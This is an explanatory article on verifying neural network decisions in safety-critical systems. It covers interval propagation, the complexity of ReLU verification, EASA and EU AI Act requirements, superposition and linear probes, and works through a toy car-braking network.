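# Explaining neural network decisions in parts to verify them for safety-critical use

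## Why a neural network is hard to check step by step

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers, such as the pixels of a camera image, into another, such as a score for each possible decision. Engineers choose the function's general form, but nobody decides what any one of the numbers inside it is for. A training procedure adjusts these numbers, which can range from a few hundred to many billions in total, until the function's outputs fit a collection of examples.

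Checking a neural network's decisions matters most where a wrong one can injure someone, as in cars and aircraft. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) describes two processes that trust in such products rests on. In certification, the manufacturer must show an authority before release that the product behaves correctly. In explanation, someone accounts for unexpected behaviour after it happens, for example in an investigation. With ordinary software, an engineer can do both by following the program's steps, because its programmers gave each step a meaning. An engineer can also inspect every step of a neural network, but those steps don't come with meanings. Researchers have therefore tried to explain network decisions in parts. They try to find pieces of the computation that do have a meaning, check those pieces, and work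 out how much of the decision the checks cover.

### Layers, weights and activations

A network consists of layers of nodes, often called neurons. Nodes between the inputs and the outputs are called hidden nodes. A node multiplies each value it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a number called a bias. It then applies an activation function to the sum, and the result is the node's activation. A very common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A ReLU node is active when its sum is positive and inactive otherwise. Without activation functions, the whole stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum.

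A toy network for braking a car shows how this works. It has three inputs, each scaled to run from 0 to 1: the closing speed x1, the distance to the obstacle x2, and the brightness of the scene x3. It computes

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
h2 = ReLU(x3 − 0.5)
y  = h1 − 0.2·h2
```

and the car brakes when y exceeds 0.1. The hidden node h1 has weights 1, −1 and 0 and a bias of 0, while h2 has weights 0, 0 and 1 and a bias of −0.5. The output node has weights 1 and −0.2 and no activation function. Suppose the car is closing fast on something near, in a rather dim scene, so that the inputs are (0.9, 0.3, 0.4). Then h1 = ReLU(0.6) = 0.6. The sum for h2 is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, which ReLU replaces with 0. The output is y = 0.6 − 0.2·0 = 0.6, well above 0.1, and the car brakes.

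*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) compares two networks with the same structure, each with two inputs, a and b, and three hidden ReLU nodes. The first uses only 1, −1 and 0 as weights and computes the larger input exactly, as ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b). It is easy to read only because its weights are simple and each hidden node does one recognisable thing, and training does not favour weights of that kind. The second network has weights such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.13, and Bollig remarks that it is less clear what it computes. It returns 3.049 for (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93), so it appears to compute the maximum slightly inaccurately.

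Algebra partly confirms this. For positive inputs at which the second hidden node is active, the output equals 0.9991·ReLU(a − b) + 0.9972·b − 0.0048·a + 0.07, which is very nearly the maximum plus 0.07. At (4, 0), however, that node drops to zero and the output is 4.38 instead of 4. So the description "it computes the maximum" is roughly right for some inputs and noticeably wrong for others. It also doesn't explain what each node does, since the first hidden node computes 0.33a + 0.2b, which has no evident meaning. A patient reader can work all this out by hand for three hidden nodes, but not for three thousand.

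In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah (2022) compares a network's weights to the instructions of a compiled program and its activations to the contents of the program's memory. He points out that a line such as y = x + 5 is meaningless until one knows what x and y are. Someone reverse engineering a compiled program must therefore divide its memory into variables before working out what each one represents. A network's activations must be divided in the same way, but the divisions often do not line up with the boundaries between nodes.

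### The missing trace from requirement to code

Suppose instead that an engineer writes the braking rule by hand. She starts from a requirement, "brake when the car is closing too fast for the gap", and refines it into steps she can program: subtract distance from closing speed, treat a negative answer as zero, and compare the result with a threshold. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, calls these steps low-level requirements, meaning those "from which Source Code can be directly implemented without further information". She then writes a line that sets a variable with a name like `speed_surplus`, and above it a comment, called a trace, with the requirement's number. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018), the source of this account of traces, stresses that a trace does not prove anything, but it forces someone to think about why the line is there.

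Certifiers want to trace requirements forward to the code and code back to the requirements. According to NASA's software engineering handbook, the forward trace exposes required functions that nobody implemented, and the backward trace exposes functions that nobody asked for.

Engineers cannot trace a trained network's requirements to particular lines of code, or trace those lines back to requirements. The code performs multiplication and addition, and it is the same whether the network brakes a car or sorts photographs. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) explains that the function sits in a large set of parameters, so a requirement cannot be linked to a particular line. Aravantinos and Diehl add that training changes values in memory, not the code. They also doubt that engineers could refine the requirement far enough. If someone could break "recognise a pedestrian"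 into sub-tasks precise enough to program, there would be little reason to train a network for it. They acknowledge that this difficulty comes from the tasks people give to networks, not from networks as such. The task in the braking example, for instance, can be broken down well.

Another diagnosis seems to me_placeholder

(Drafting slip: delete the unfinished line above. The section continues here.)

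A neural network with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same input. The braking network, for example, returns 0.6 for (0.9, 0.3, 0.4) every time. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) disagrees, and argues that networks are hard to check because they break this assumption. It quotes CoDANN II, a European study of design assurance, according to which "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic". That link is statistical because requirements reach the weights through examples, not because the network's output varies.

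*Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (Cheng, Diehl and colleagues, 2017) is one of the earlier papers to describe the problem in certifiers' terms. According to the paper, existing standards require a valid specification, an implementation that people can understand, and an implementation that is correct. Developers usually show that people can understand a program by tracing its requirements to its code, but they can't do this with layers of neurons. They usually show that a program is correct by testing its branches, under a criterion called modified condition/decision coverage. A network with a smooth activation function such as the arctangent has no branches, so a single test satisfies the criterion and shows almost nothing. With ReLU, every node is a branch, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of nodes.

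They proposed replacing the trace from requirement to code with one from neuron to feature, which states the conditions under which individual neurons become active. They combined this with formal proof of safety properties and checks on the training data. They tested the scheme on a network that suggests motions for a car on a motorway, requiring that it never suggest a large leftward velocity when another vehicle is on the left. Formal analysis found wide differences between networks trained on the same data. The largest lateral velocity it found was 0.47 m/s for one network and 2.11 m/s for another, and not all of the networks could guarantee the property. They reported that available techniques for tracing neurons to features gave only a partial understanding.

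Others trace the data instead. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues treat the datasets as the high-level requirements of an airport-sign detector and tag each image with the conditions it covers, such as fog, dusk or a particular airport. A reviewer can then spot a condition missing from the datasets, but the tags don't show what the network does with the images.

### Intermediate results

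Verifying a network with the neuron-to-feature idea requires a more precise definition. An intermediate result is an internal value that has a stated meaning, can be checked on its own, and is used by the network to reach its output. In the braking network, h1 is an intermediate result whose stated meaning is "the amount by which closing speed exceeds distance, or zero if it does not". An engineer can check this by comparing h1 with x1 − x2 on any input, without looking at the braking decision.

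To find out whether the network uses h1, she can ablate it, which means removing its contribution and recomputing everything downstream. At (0.9, 0.3, 0.4), setting h1 to 0 gives y = 0 − 0.2·0 = 0, and the car no longer brakes. Ablating h2 at the same input changes nothing, because h2 is already 0. But an ablation is evidence only about the inputs it was run on, and h2 does matter at others. At (0.5, 0.35, 1), a bright scene, h1 is 0.15 and h2 is 0.5, so y is 0.05 and the car does not brake. Ablating h2 here raises y to 0.15, and the car brakes.

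An activation does not necessarily meet this standard. Every node produces one, and the network may depend on it, as Bollig's second network depends on 0.33a + 0.2b, but nobody has given that number a meaning to check. Adding a label is not enough, because the label may be wrong. If an engineer labels h2 "glare from the sun", the label is wrong when a white lorry fills the camera's view, since h2 measures any brightness above 0.5.

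An explanation written afterwards fails in a different way, because the network does not use it. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) reviews methods including integrated gradients, which gives each input a score for its share in a decision. It moves in a straight line from a chosen baseline input to the actual one and adds up how strongly the output responds to each input on the way. For the braking decision at (0.9, 0.3, 0.4), a baseline of (0, 0, 0) gives 0.9 for closing speed, −0.3 for distance and 0 for brightness. A baseline of (0, 1, 0), with the obstacle far away, gives about 0.34, 0.26 and 0. Distance counts against braking with the first baseline and in favour of it with the second. Both sets of scores are calculated correctly and add up to 0.6. They differ because each compares the actual input with a different baseline, which the analyst chose. The value of h1 is 0.6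 in either case. Changing the scores would not change what the car does, though they may still help an investigator.

### What a verifier does

Running the network on (0.9, 0.3, 0.4) shows its output for that input only. A verifier is a program that tries to determine whether the network meets a specification for every input in a stated set. A specification states precisely which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. The verifier either proves that the network meets the specification, finds a counterexample, or returns no answer.

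A specification might require the car to brake whenever closing speed is at least 0.8 and distance is at most 0.4, whatever the brightness. Infinitely many inputs meet these conditions, so testing cannot cover them all. A verifier can instead use interval propagation, which passes whole ranges of values through the network. At each step, it calculates the smallest and largest values the next quantity could take.

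| Quantity | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| x1 − x2 | 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| h1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| x3 − 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| h2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| y | 0.4 − 0.2·0.5 = 0.3 | 1 − 0.2·0 = 1 |

Since y never falls below 0.3, the car brakes on every input in the set. Proving this took five lines of arithmetic. If the ranges change to 0.5 to 0.6 for closing speed and 0.3 to 0.35 for distance, the interval for y becomes 0.05 to 0.3. This interval includes values on both sides of the threshold, so the bounds alone no longer prove whether the car always brakes. The corner that produced the lower bound, (0.5, 0.35, 1), is a counterexample, because y is 0.05 there and the car does not brake.

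A verifier is sound if a specification holds whenever the verifier reports that it does. It is complete if it never returns "no answer" and any violation it reports is real. Interval propagation is sound but incomplete, and it looks better than it is on the braking network because each input there feeds only one hidden node. In Bollig's exact maximum network, the output cannot exceed 1 for inputs between 0 and 1, but interval propagation gives an upper bound of 2 because it allows up to 1 for ReLU(a − b) and up to 1 for ReLU(b). The two terms cannot reach 1 together, since the first does so only when b is 0, but interval propagation bounds each term separately.

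Fast methods for bounding a node's value can overestimate it, and better bounds only partly correct this. In a worked example from Kwiatkowska and Zhang, two inputs between −1 and 1 feed a node whose true maximum is 6. Plain intervals give a maximum of 8. Bounding each ReLU between two straight lines, which keeps the bounds expressed in terms of the inputs, lowers this to 7. The remaining gap comes from using a fast approximation instead of an exact calculation. If a specification requires the node to stay below 6.5, for example, the node meets it, but the bound of 7 can't prove that.

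A verifier that is sound in theory can also lose that guarantee when implemented. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) ran their Reluplex verifier in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, and listed stronger soundness guarantees among their future work.

### Why exact answers are expensive

A complete verifier has to handle each ReLU exactly, and the obvious way is to split the problem into cases. For the maximum network, if a is at least b, then ReLU(a − b) is a − b and the output is a, which is at most 1. If a is less than b, the output is b, which is also at most 1. Together, the two cases prove the bound that interval propagation could not. Within each case the network is a linear function, and fast methods exist for linear problems. But n ReLU nodes can require 2^n cases, and the aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified had 300 ReLU nodes each.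 Their program made the search manageable by splitting only when necessary, since many of the nodes did not affect the search.

Refinements of this kind are unlikely to remove the difficulty completely. Katz and colleagues showed that deciding whether some allowed input leads to a specified set of outputs is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A problem is in NP if every correct "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly. It is NP-complete if, in addition, a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem in NP. Nobody knows a method that solves all cases of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

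The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "A or B or not C". With 1 for true and 0 for false, 1 − x expresses "not", and 1 − ReLU(1 − (p + q + r)) equals 1 if at least one of p, q and r is 1, and 0 if none is. A final node adds up the results for all n clauses. The output can reach n exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that always worked quickly could also be used to solve every such puzzle quickly.

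This argument originally had a gap. Network inputs are real numbers, so the proof needs a component that rules out values such as 0.5, which are neither true nor false. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) found that the original component let values between 0 and 1 through, and replaced it with one that computes |x − ½| − ½, which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues fixed the same fault in a later version, and the theorem still holds.

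Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem remains NP-hard even for a network with a single layer and a single output. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that proving no bad input exists is also hard in the worst case, even when the inputs may vary only within a very small region.

Sälzer and Lange also found that the hardness comes from determining which ReLU nodes are active and which are inactive. Once that pattern is given, the rest is a linear problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, so exact verification takes only polynomial time for networks with at most some fixed number of ReLU nodes. This is a practical reason to work in parts, because a component with few ReLU nodes takes little computation to verify exactly. However, a proof about one component doesn't establish anything about the braking decision until someone connects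 it to the rest.

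## Deciding what has to be shown, and to whom

An engineer who says she can explain why a car braked may mean that the car always brakes when it should, that certain inputs were enough to determine this decision, that a value inside the network correctly represents a fact about the road, or that a particular part of the network produced the decision. One of these claims can be true while another is false, and each needs its own kind of evidence. Anyone checking a network therefore has to decide first which claim they need to verify.

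### Four claims about one decision

Every claim about a network needs a declared domain, the set of inputs it covers. For the braking network, the domain is every combination of closing speed x1, distance x2 and brightness x3, each from 0 to 1. The network computes h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x3 − 0.5), and the car brakes when y = h1 − 0.2·h2 exceeds 0.1. The decision to explain is braking at (0.9, 0.3, 0.4), where h1 is 0.6 and h2 is 0.

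| Claim | Precise statement |
|---|---|
| Specification | On every input with x1 ≥ 0.8 and x2 ≤ 0.4, the car brakes. |
| Sufficiency | With x1 = 0.9 and x2 = 0.3, the car brakes for every x3 from 0 to 1. |
| Reporting | On every input, h1 is within 0.05 of the amount by which the true closing speed exceeds the true distance, counting a negative amount as zero. |
| Mechanism | At (0.9, 0.3, 0.4), setting h1 to 0 stops the braking, and no value of h2 from 0 to 0.5 stops it while h1 stays at 0.6. |

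A single input on which the car failed to brake would have refuted the specification claim, but interval propagation has already proved it. A car that braked all the time would also satisfy the claim, so the engineer must add another specification to rule out needless braking, for instance that the car never brakes when closing speed is no greater than distance. This specification also holds, because h1 is then 0 and y cannot rise above 0.

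The sufficiency claim concerns one decision. Brightness can lower y by at most 0.1, so y stays at 0.5 or more and the claim is true. Closing speed and distance together are then a sufficient explanation, a set of input features that fixes the decision whatever values the others take within a stated range. Neither is enough alone, because the car does not brake at (0.9, 1, 0.4) or at (0, 0.3, 0.4). Whether a set of features is sufficient can depend on the stated range. At (0.5, 0.35, 0.4) the car brakes with y at 0.15, but in full brightness y falls to 0.05, so speed and distance do not settle that decision. They would settle it if brightness could never exceed 0.7, because y would then stay at 0.11 or above.

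The reporting claim relates h1 to actual conditions on the road. h1 matches x1 − x2 exactly by its formula, but x1 and x2 are sensor readings. If each reading can be off by up to 0.02, h1 can be off by up to 0.04 and the claim holds. If the distance reading can be off by 0.1, the claim can fail. For example, with a true distance of 0.3 and a reading of 0.4, h1 is 0.5 when it should be 0.6. For a network that reads camera images, nobody has a formula for the true answer, so engineers have to compare the internal value with independent measurements, and their conclusion is statistical. If 3,000 independent tests that are representative of real driving turn up no error, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

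A mechanism is a set of internal components that together perform an identifiable step of the computation. Engineers test a claim about a mechanism by changing components and checking whether the decision changes. Consider the claim that h1 alone produced the decision to brake at (0.9, 0.3, 0.4). Ablating h1 stops the braking, and changing h2 does not, because y stays between 0.5 and 0.6 for every value h2 can take. Both results support the claim. At (0.5, 0.35, 0.4), however, the same claim fails, because raising h2 to 0.5 stops the braking even though h1 has not changed. Whether h1 alone produced this second decision depends on which replacement values for h2 the engineer allows, so a mechanism claim has to state them.

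Understanding a network is therefore different from verifying it. Suppose a specification requires the car to brake whenever closing speed exceeds distance by 0.15 or more. At (0.5, 0.35, 1), h1 has the correct value, 0.15, and an engineer can follow every step, yet the car does not brake. Conversely, interval propagation would have worked just as well if neither hidden node had a meaning. Because the nodes are readable, the engineer can trace the failure to the weight on brightness and knows what to change.

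### What EASA asks for

Regulators decide which of these claims an applicant has to support. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its expectations in Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. Issue 02 covers systems that assist a person (Level 1) and systems that act under a person's oversight (Level 2). It is not a regulation, but EASA can make such objectives binding on particular projects. It did this for the objectives in Issue 01 with *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), a special condition for small aeroplanes. EASA's existing rules did not deal adequately with explainability, so the special condition required applicants to show that they met every applicable objective in Issue 01.

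In Issue 02, EASA defines AI explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on "how an AI/ML application produces its results", with appropriate detail and timing. Taken literally, an account of how a network produces its results is a claim about its mechanism. The word "appropriate" makes the definition considerably looser, because the appropriate detail and timing depend on who is asking.

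EASA distinguishes two kinds of explainability. Operational explainability is for people who use the system at work, such as pilots and air traffic controllers. Development and post-operational explainability is for the engineers who build and maintain the system, the authorities who approve it and the investigators who examine accidents. In the braking example, a driver might need only a message that the car is braking for a nearby obstacle, but needs it immediately. An investigator can wait for weeks but may want to know that h1 was 0.6 and h2 was 0.

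EASA lists needs for developers, authorities and investigators that go beyond performance figures. These include establishing causal relationships between a model's inputs and outputs, finding the model's limits, and identifying and explaining errors in particular areas of the input space. Engineers can meet some of these needs without examining the network's internals. A sufficiency claim, for instance, relates only inputs to an output. Explaining why a network makes a certain error is more likely to require describing the mechanism inside it. EASA observes that these groups want a very detailed view of the system's "inner function".

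The development objectives let the applicant choose the method. The applicant has to identify who, apart from end users, needs explanations and what each of them needs, then document methods that meet those needs for the model or its individual outputs. An applicant could in principle offer input scores such as integrated gradients, if it could show that they met a real need. It would not automatically have to find a circuit or prove anything about an internal value. EASA also expects the system to record data for safety monitoring and accident investigation.

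Learning assurance is the larger part of the work. EASA defines it as the planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements at a specified level of performance, generalise to unseen data, and be robust. This supports a statistical version of the specification claim. The applicant shows that the car fails to brake on at most a stated fraction of the inputs in the set, instead of showing that it brakes on every one.

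*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the process behind learning assurance. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design down one side and verification up the other. EASA and Daedalean, a company that develops flight software, extended the V to a W. After setting the requirements, developers prepare the datasets, plan the training, train the model and evaluate it on test data. They then install it on the aircraft's computer, verify it again there, and check independently that they used the data correctly. The study also identifies explanation methods and what they contribute to learning assurance and human-machine interaction.

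Verifying again after installation matters for all four claims, because the installed network may differ from the one engineers analysed. Suppose a chip can store the braking network's weights only in steps of 0.25, so that −0.2 becomes −0.25. At (0.6, 0.38, 1) the original network gives y = 0.22 − 0.1 = 0.12 and the car brakes. The stored version gives 0.22 − 0.125 = 0.095 and the car does not brake. Cima and colleagues therefore treat it as fundamental that performance guarantees still hold after the move from the development environment to the operational one.

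### Assurance levels and the closed black box

How much evidence an applicant needs depends on how much harm a failure could do. Aviation engineers assign each item of software or hardware a development assurance level, from A if its failure could be catastrophic, B if hazardous and C if major, down to E if it would have no safety effect. A catastrophic failure must be extremely improbable, which means a chance of less than one in a billion per hour, according to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a blog post for drone operators. By the arithmetic used above for 3,000 tests, showing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 300,000 years for one aircraft. For conventional software, authorities rely instead on disciplined development, including traces from requirements to code, which a trained network lacks.

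In Issue 02, EASA initially accepts supervised learning, in which a network trains on labelled examples, only if the machine-learning component contains no items at level A or B, the two highest levels. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, it accepts only level D. EASA sets these limits because it has little operational experience with the guidance, and because there are not yet accepted ways to meet some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels.

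Designers of conventional systems can sometimes assign an item a lower level because an independent item backs it up. EASA does not allow this for items inside a machine-learning component. It makes no exception for networks that an applicant can explain unusually well, so better explanations alone do not make a network eligible for levels A and B. They could help develop the missing ways of meeting the objectives, and EASA says it will revisit the limit as experience grows.

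In Issue 02, EASA also acknowledges that "we may not always be able to open the 'AI black box'" far enough to satisfy every objective on assurance and human factors. The applicant may then have to use what EASA calls safety risk mitigation, which means addressing the remaining risk in another way, for instance by monitoring the network while it runs. An applicant can therefore leave some of the network unexplained, but has to deal with the risk that this creates.

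The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, has asked for a stricter rule. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article on EASA's proposals, it calls black-box systems unsuitable for aircraft, safety systems, air traffic control and maintenance if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. It also wants authorities to certify AI to the same standards as any other system. Applied strictly, this position would require something like a mechanism claim for approval and would exclude most deep networks, including many whose failure would have minor effects. EASA's approach admits such networks but limits the harm they could do. Which approach is better depends largely on whether one trusts performance evidence at level C without an account of the internals.

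### The drafts of 2025 and 2026

EASA is now turning the Concept Paper into rules, and the terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, name Issue 02 as the basis. The first proposal, NPA 2025-07, appeared on 10 November 2025 and contains general specifications for trustworthy AI. A second proposal is meant to connect these to the existing rules for each area of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency was moving towards these domain-specific requirements.

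NPA 2025-07 still limits the criticality of AI systems, but the limit may have changed. EASA told Halldale that it was "initially limiting the criticality level of AI systems", without naming levels. According to a 120magl blog post, the draft excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic and uses assurance levels numbered from AL2 to AL6. Catastrophic failures correspond to level A, so if the post is accurate, the draft may allow some level B systems, which Issue 02 excluded. A blog post is weak evidence for the wording of a rule, so the question remains open for applicants with level B systems.

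The elements that EASA described to Halldale still include explainability and safety risk mitigation. The agency emphasizes that operators must be able to understand the system's limitations and step in when necessary. 120magl likewise places explainability under human-centred design, as the ability to tell an operator why the system made a recommendation. This information is for users, and a system could provide it without anyone having identified a mechanism.

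Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper followed on 3 June 2026. EASA (2026) describes it as adding advanced automation (Level 3), reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, and took comments until 12 August. On its consultation page EASA still calls the issue "proposed". mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal blog's summary of the opening chapters, reports that EASA has kept the split between operational and development explainability. It also reports two changes that bear on the limits in Issue 02:

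- A system that makes operations demonstrably safer overall could earn a reduction of one assurance level, though never for the most catastrophic failures. Issue 02 allowed no reductions.
- Safety risk mitigation now deals with automation that runs with little or no direct human oversight. In Issue 02 its purpose was to cover what nobody could explain.

The summary does not mention whether levels A and B remain excluded. It reports that EASA considers exhaustive verification of a learning system impossible and aims to bound the uncertainty instead. A precise description of the conditions in which the system may operate serves as a "proxy" for traceability. An engineer who cannot trace an output to a requirement can at least show that the system produced it under those conditions.

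In a separate paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants about the boundaries of the operational domain, the selection of data, the model's performance, generalisation and robustness, and the human role. It does not suggest asking for the steps by which the model reaches a decision. EASA also says that an AI tool needs qualification if an organisation relies on its output in a safety-related activity without checking it fully and independently. This rule could apply to an AI program that labels the internal components of a neural network used in flight.

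The main industry standard is also unfinished. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, are developing it jointly as ARP6983 and ED-324. Their slides for a meeting with the US Federal Aviation Administration, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a target publication date of June 2026. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page still lists the standard as a draft and now gives a target of 31 December 2026. Reports with supporting information and worked use cases are due in mid-2027.

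The draft covers only supervised learning in models that stop learning before they enter service, and developers cannot use it above level C. For aircraft, this matches Issue 02. For air traffic control software, the draft extends to software assurance level 2, which EASA excluded. SAE International and EUROCAE acknowledge that people cannot directly understand a complex model's design or trace it to functional needs. They propose a "performance-based approach" instead, in which safety depends on performance thresholds and acceptable error. An applicant following the draft would argue mainly for the statistical version of the specification claim and would not have to identify a mechanism.

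ISO/IEC TS 22440 addresses similar concerns across industries. It covers the functional safety of systems that use AI, meaning safety that depends on equipment working correctly. The specification was still in draft in 2025, so for guidance developers had ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report with no binding requirements.

### Cars, medical devices and the EU AI Act

For road vehicles, the specific document is ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in December 2024. It is binding only if a law or contract adopts it. According to Critical Systems Labs, a safety consultancy, the older standard ISO 26262 covers whether engineers have implemented a function correctly, and ISO 21448, also older, covers whether the function is safe enough as intended. ISO/PAS 8800 adds whether people can trust the AI system's decisions. The consultancy quotes the specification as stating that "it is not possible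 to provide detailed requirements" that would secure an acceptably low risk. Manufacturers therefore have to build an assurance case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for its use. That evidence may include an account of the system's internal workings, but manufacturers could also rely on data, tests and monitoring.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration judges whether a medical device is safe and effective for its intended use, or substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Its draft guidance of January 2025 on AI-enabled devices recommends that manufacturers describe the model and its data, report performance for relevant groups of patients, and plan for monitoring. Such guidance is not binding. Under the transparency principles that the agency issued with the Canadian and British regulators in June 2024, manufacturers should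 tell users about a device's performance and, "when available", its logic, so a manufacturer can follow the principles without explaining how the network reached a result. Since 2 February 2026, binding quality rules based on ISO 13485 have also governed how manufacturers design and check devices, but they do not require an explanation of a network's internals either.

The EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include safety components of many regulated products and systems for uses such as hiring and managing critical infrastructure. Articles 8 to 15 require risk management, data governance, documentation, records, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The technical documentation must describe the general logic of the system and its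 algorithms. This account of internal workings is coarse, since a provider could describe how a network's layers work and how it was trained without identifying the mechanism behind any decision. Article 86 gives people significantly affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it does not require anyone to trace the decision through hidden nodes.

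These articles apply to aircraft and cars only indirectly. EU lawmakers must take the requirements into account when they write the rules for those products. Article 108 covers aviation, and EASA drew up NPA 2025-07 in response. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations apply in phases. As adopted, it set start dates of 2 August 2026 for listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2027 for systems in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Anyone planning an approval can find the applicable date in the current consolidated text of the Act.

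## Checking whether a trained network has separable parts

Ordinary training does not require a network's internal values to have meanings the way h1 does in the braking network. Training may still produce meaningful parts, and researchers have looked for them in single neurons, combinations of neurons and whole subnetworks.

### Several features in one neuron

A feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of a pedestrian. The simplest part would be a neuron that responds to only one feature, and researchers have found some, including neurons in image classifiers that detect curves. Many others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, code fragments and proper names. An engineer cannot check such a neuron against a single meaning.

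In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed the superposition hypothesis, that a layer can represent more features than it has values. Under this hypothesis, each feature has a direction, which is a fixed pattern across the layer's values, and the patterns overlap.

Suppose that a layer has only two values, u and v, and must record whether a scene contains a pedestrian (p), a cyclist (c) and a lorry (l), each 1 if present and 0 if not. It can spread the three directions evenly, 120 degrees apart:

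```
u = p − 0.5·c − 0.5·l
v = 0.87·c − 0.87·l
```

The next layer estimates each feature by weighting u and v with that feature's pattern and applying ReLU. For the cyclist feature, this gives ReLU(−0.5u + 0.87v).

| Objects in the scene | u | v | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pedestrian and cyclist | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
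| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network recovers a single object exactly, because the other two estimates are −0.5 and ReLU sets them to zero. It recovers two objects at half strength. When all three are present, u and v are the same as on an empty road.

Training can still favour this arrangement if the features are rare. Suppose each object appears independently in 5% of scenes. The squared error, summed over the three estimates, then averages about 0.004, compared with about 0.048 for a layer that records the pedestrian and the cyclist exactly and always outputs the average for the lorry. If each object appeared in half of all scenes, this arrangement would have an error of 0.56 and the layer that drops the lorry would do better, with an error of 0.25. Elhage and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained small networks to store five features in two values. The networks stored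 only the two most important features when all five were almost always present, but stored all five when each was absent 90% of the time.

This is a problem for safety because training minimises the average error. All three objects appear together in only one scene in 8,000, so an arrangement that fails on those scenes barely raises the average, and training does little to prevent it. *From Approximation to Emergence* suggests that safety-critical features may need cleaner directions for this kind of reason.

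It is uncertain how far this applies to large networks. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, because they can arise even when a network has room for every feature. For example, if two neurons have the values u = p + c and v = p − c, each mixes the features p and c, but both features can be recovered because u + v = 2p and u − v = 2c. Sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few learned directions at a time, can find useful directions with or without superposition.

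### Decoding a fact from a layer

An engineer who has a feature in mind can look for its direction with a linear probe, a small classifier trained on a layer's activations using examples labelled for that feature. The probe computes a score for each possible answer as Ah + b, where h is the list of activations and A and b are the probe's weights and biases. It then picks the answer with the highest score. In the example above, a probe can detect a lone cyclist from −0.5u + 0.87v, even though u and v each mix several objects.

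An accurate probe does not prove that the layer represents the property, because the probe may have learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They studied ELMo, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers, and trained probes to predict the word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

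A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so its slightly higher accuracy was much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). A weakness of selectivity is that control accuracy depends on the layer as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the probes read from a randomly initialised model.

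Even a selective probe does not show whether the network uses the information the probe finds. Suppose the braking network had a third hidden node, h3 = ReLU(x3), with an output weight of 0. A probe could read the brightness from h3 perfectly, but changing h3 would not affect the braking.

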